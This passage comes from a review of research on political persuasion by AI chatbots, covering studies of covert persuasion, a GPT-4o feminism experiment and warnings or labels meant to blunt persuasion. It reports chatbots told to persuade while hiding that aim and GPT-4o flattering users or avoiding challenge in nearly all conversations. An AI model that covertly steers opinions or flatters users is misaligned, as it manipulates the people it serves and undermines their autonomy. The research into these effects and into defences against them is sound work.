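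Such questions make up a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A small share of conversations can still involve many people, however. For someone who has 100 conversations during a campaign, the chance of at least one about the election would be:

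1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The true share of people is probably well below this, because political conversations are concentrated among people interested in politics, just as mentions of basic income were concentrated among certain users.

Companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or romance, could provide far more contact. Their users return by choice and may trust them more than a chatbot they use for errands. In the week-long messaging experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people more often installed an app for an AI they had come to trust than for a human partner. The field experiment provides only weak evidence about politics. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the chatbot and 0.021 SD among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those people had also used the chatbot for only four weeks.

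### Opinions can move without a persuader

The discussion so far assumes that someone wants to persuade, but *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which nobody did. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated their view of feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o about it for around ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to anyone.

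One version of the model had no assigned position. The second had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and the third that it had gone too far. None had instructions to persuade.

| Model's position in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| None assigned | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
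| "Too far" | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

The model without a position moved people about as far as the one arguing that feminism had gone too far. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o leaned towards feminism as a result of its training. It introduced evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. It also hedged and changed the subject more often in the "too far" conversations. These differences need not come from the model's training, because good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer.

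The control group did not discuss the subject with anyone, so part of the shift may come from having a discussion at all. People may also have given more socially acceptable answers after talking about feminism aloud. The experiment covered one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

If the result holds for other subjects, AI can persuade people without a campaign or hidden instructions. Users would still have to raise the subject, but persuasion could occur in many more conversations than if it required either. In the Anthropic analysis, about 6% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A popular model that leans one way could push many users in that direction without anyone intending it.

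Users may not notice when a conversation changes their opinions, because how it felt was a poor guide to its effect. GPT-4o flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly all the conversations. When it did, people found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change detectably more.

### Warning people about persuasion

A simple defence is to tell people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The chatbot then argued about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

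The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Stating in the warning which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. The warning did not detectably lower trust in generative AI, whereas cards about AI's errors in health advice clearly lowered trust in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

The 48% figure depends on how one averages the results. The warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points out of 100, only about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The 48% comes from calculating a percentage for each subject and style of argument, then giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The warning clearly helped, but "about half" is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

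A warning's effect depends on what it contains. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and told all of them that a campaign was behind it. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, the shift was 6.3 points.

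The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve. People who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more, which may be why they changed their minds less. But the researchers disclosed the persuasion and the attempt to conceal it together, so people may have reacted more to the attempted concealment than to the persuasion.

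Training may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that about 15 minutes of acting out how a language model learns made people less easily persuaded by AI. Neither their trust in AI nor how much they thought they knew about it explained the change.

None of this evidence shows whether warnings change behaviour. In their housing experiment, Orchinik and Rand had participants choose which of two charities should receive $100, but they averaged this choice with four questions about attitudes and did not report it separately. Their other experiment measured only attitudes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes and judgements of the chatbot and the campaign. In the petition experiments, changes in attitudes and signatures were not clearly related, so a warning that halves attitude change may not halve the number of people who sign.

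These experiments also required people to keep talking for at least two or three exchanges after the warning. Outside an experiment, some would close the chat at once, which could make a warning more effective than the results suggest. But a company that hides its chatbot's aim will not warn users about it. A school or an election authority could give a general warning, like the one Orchinik and Rand used, without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions.
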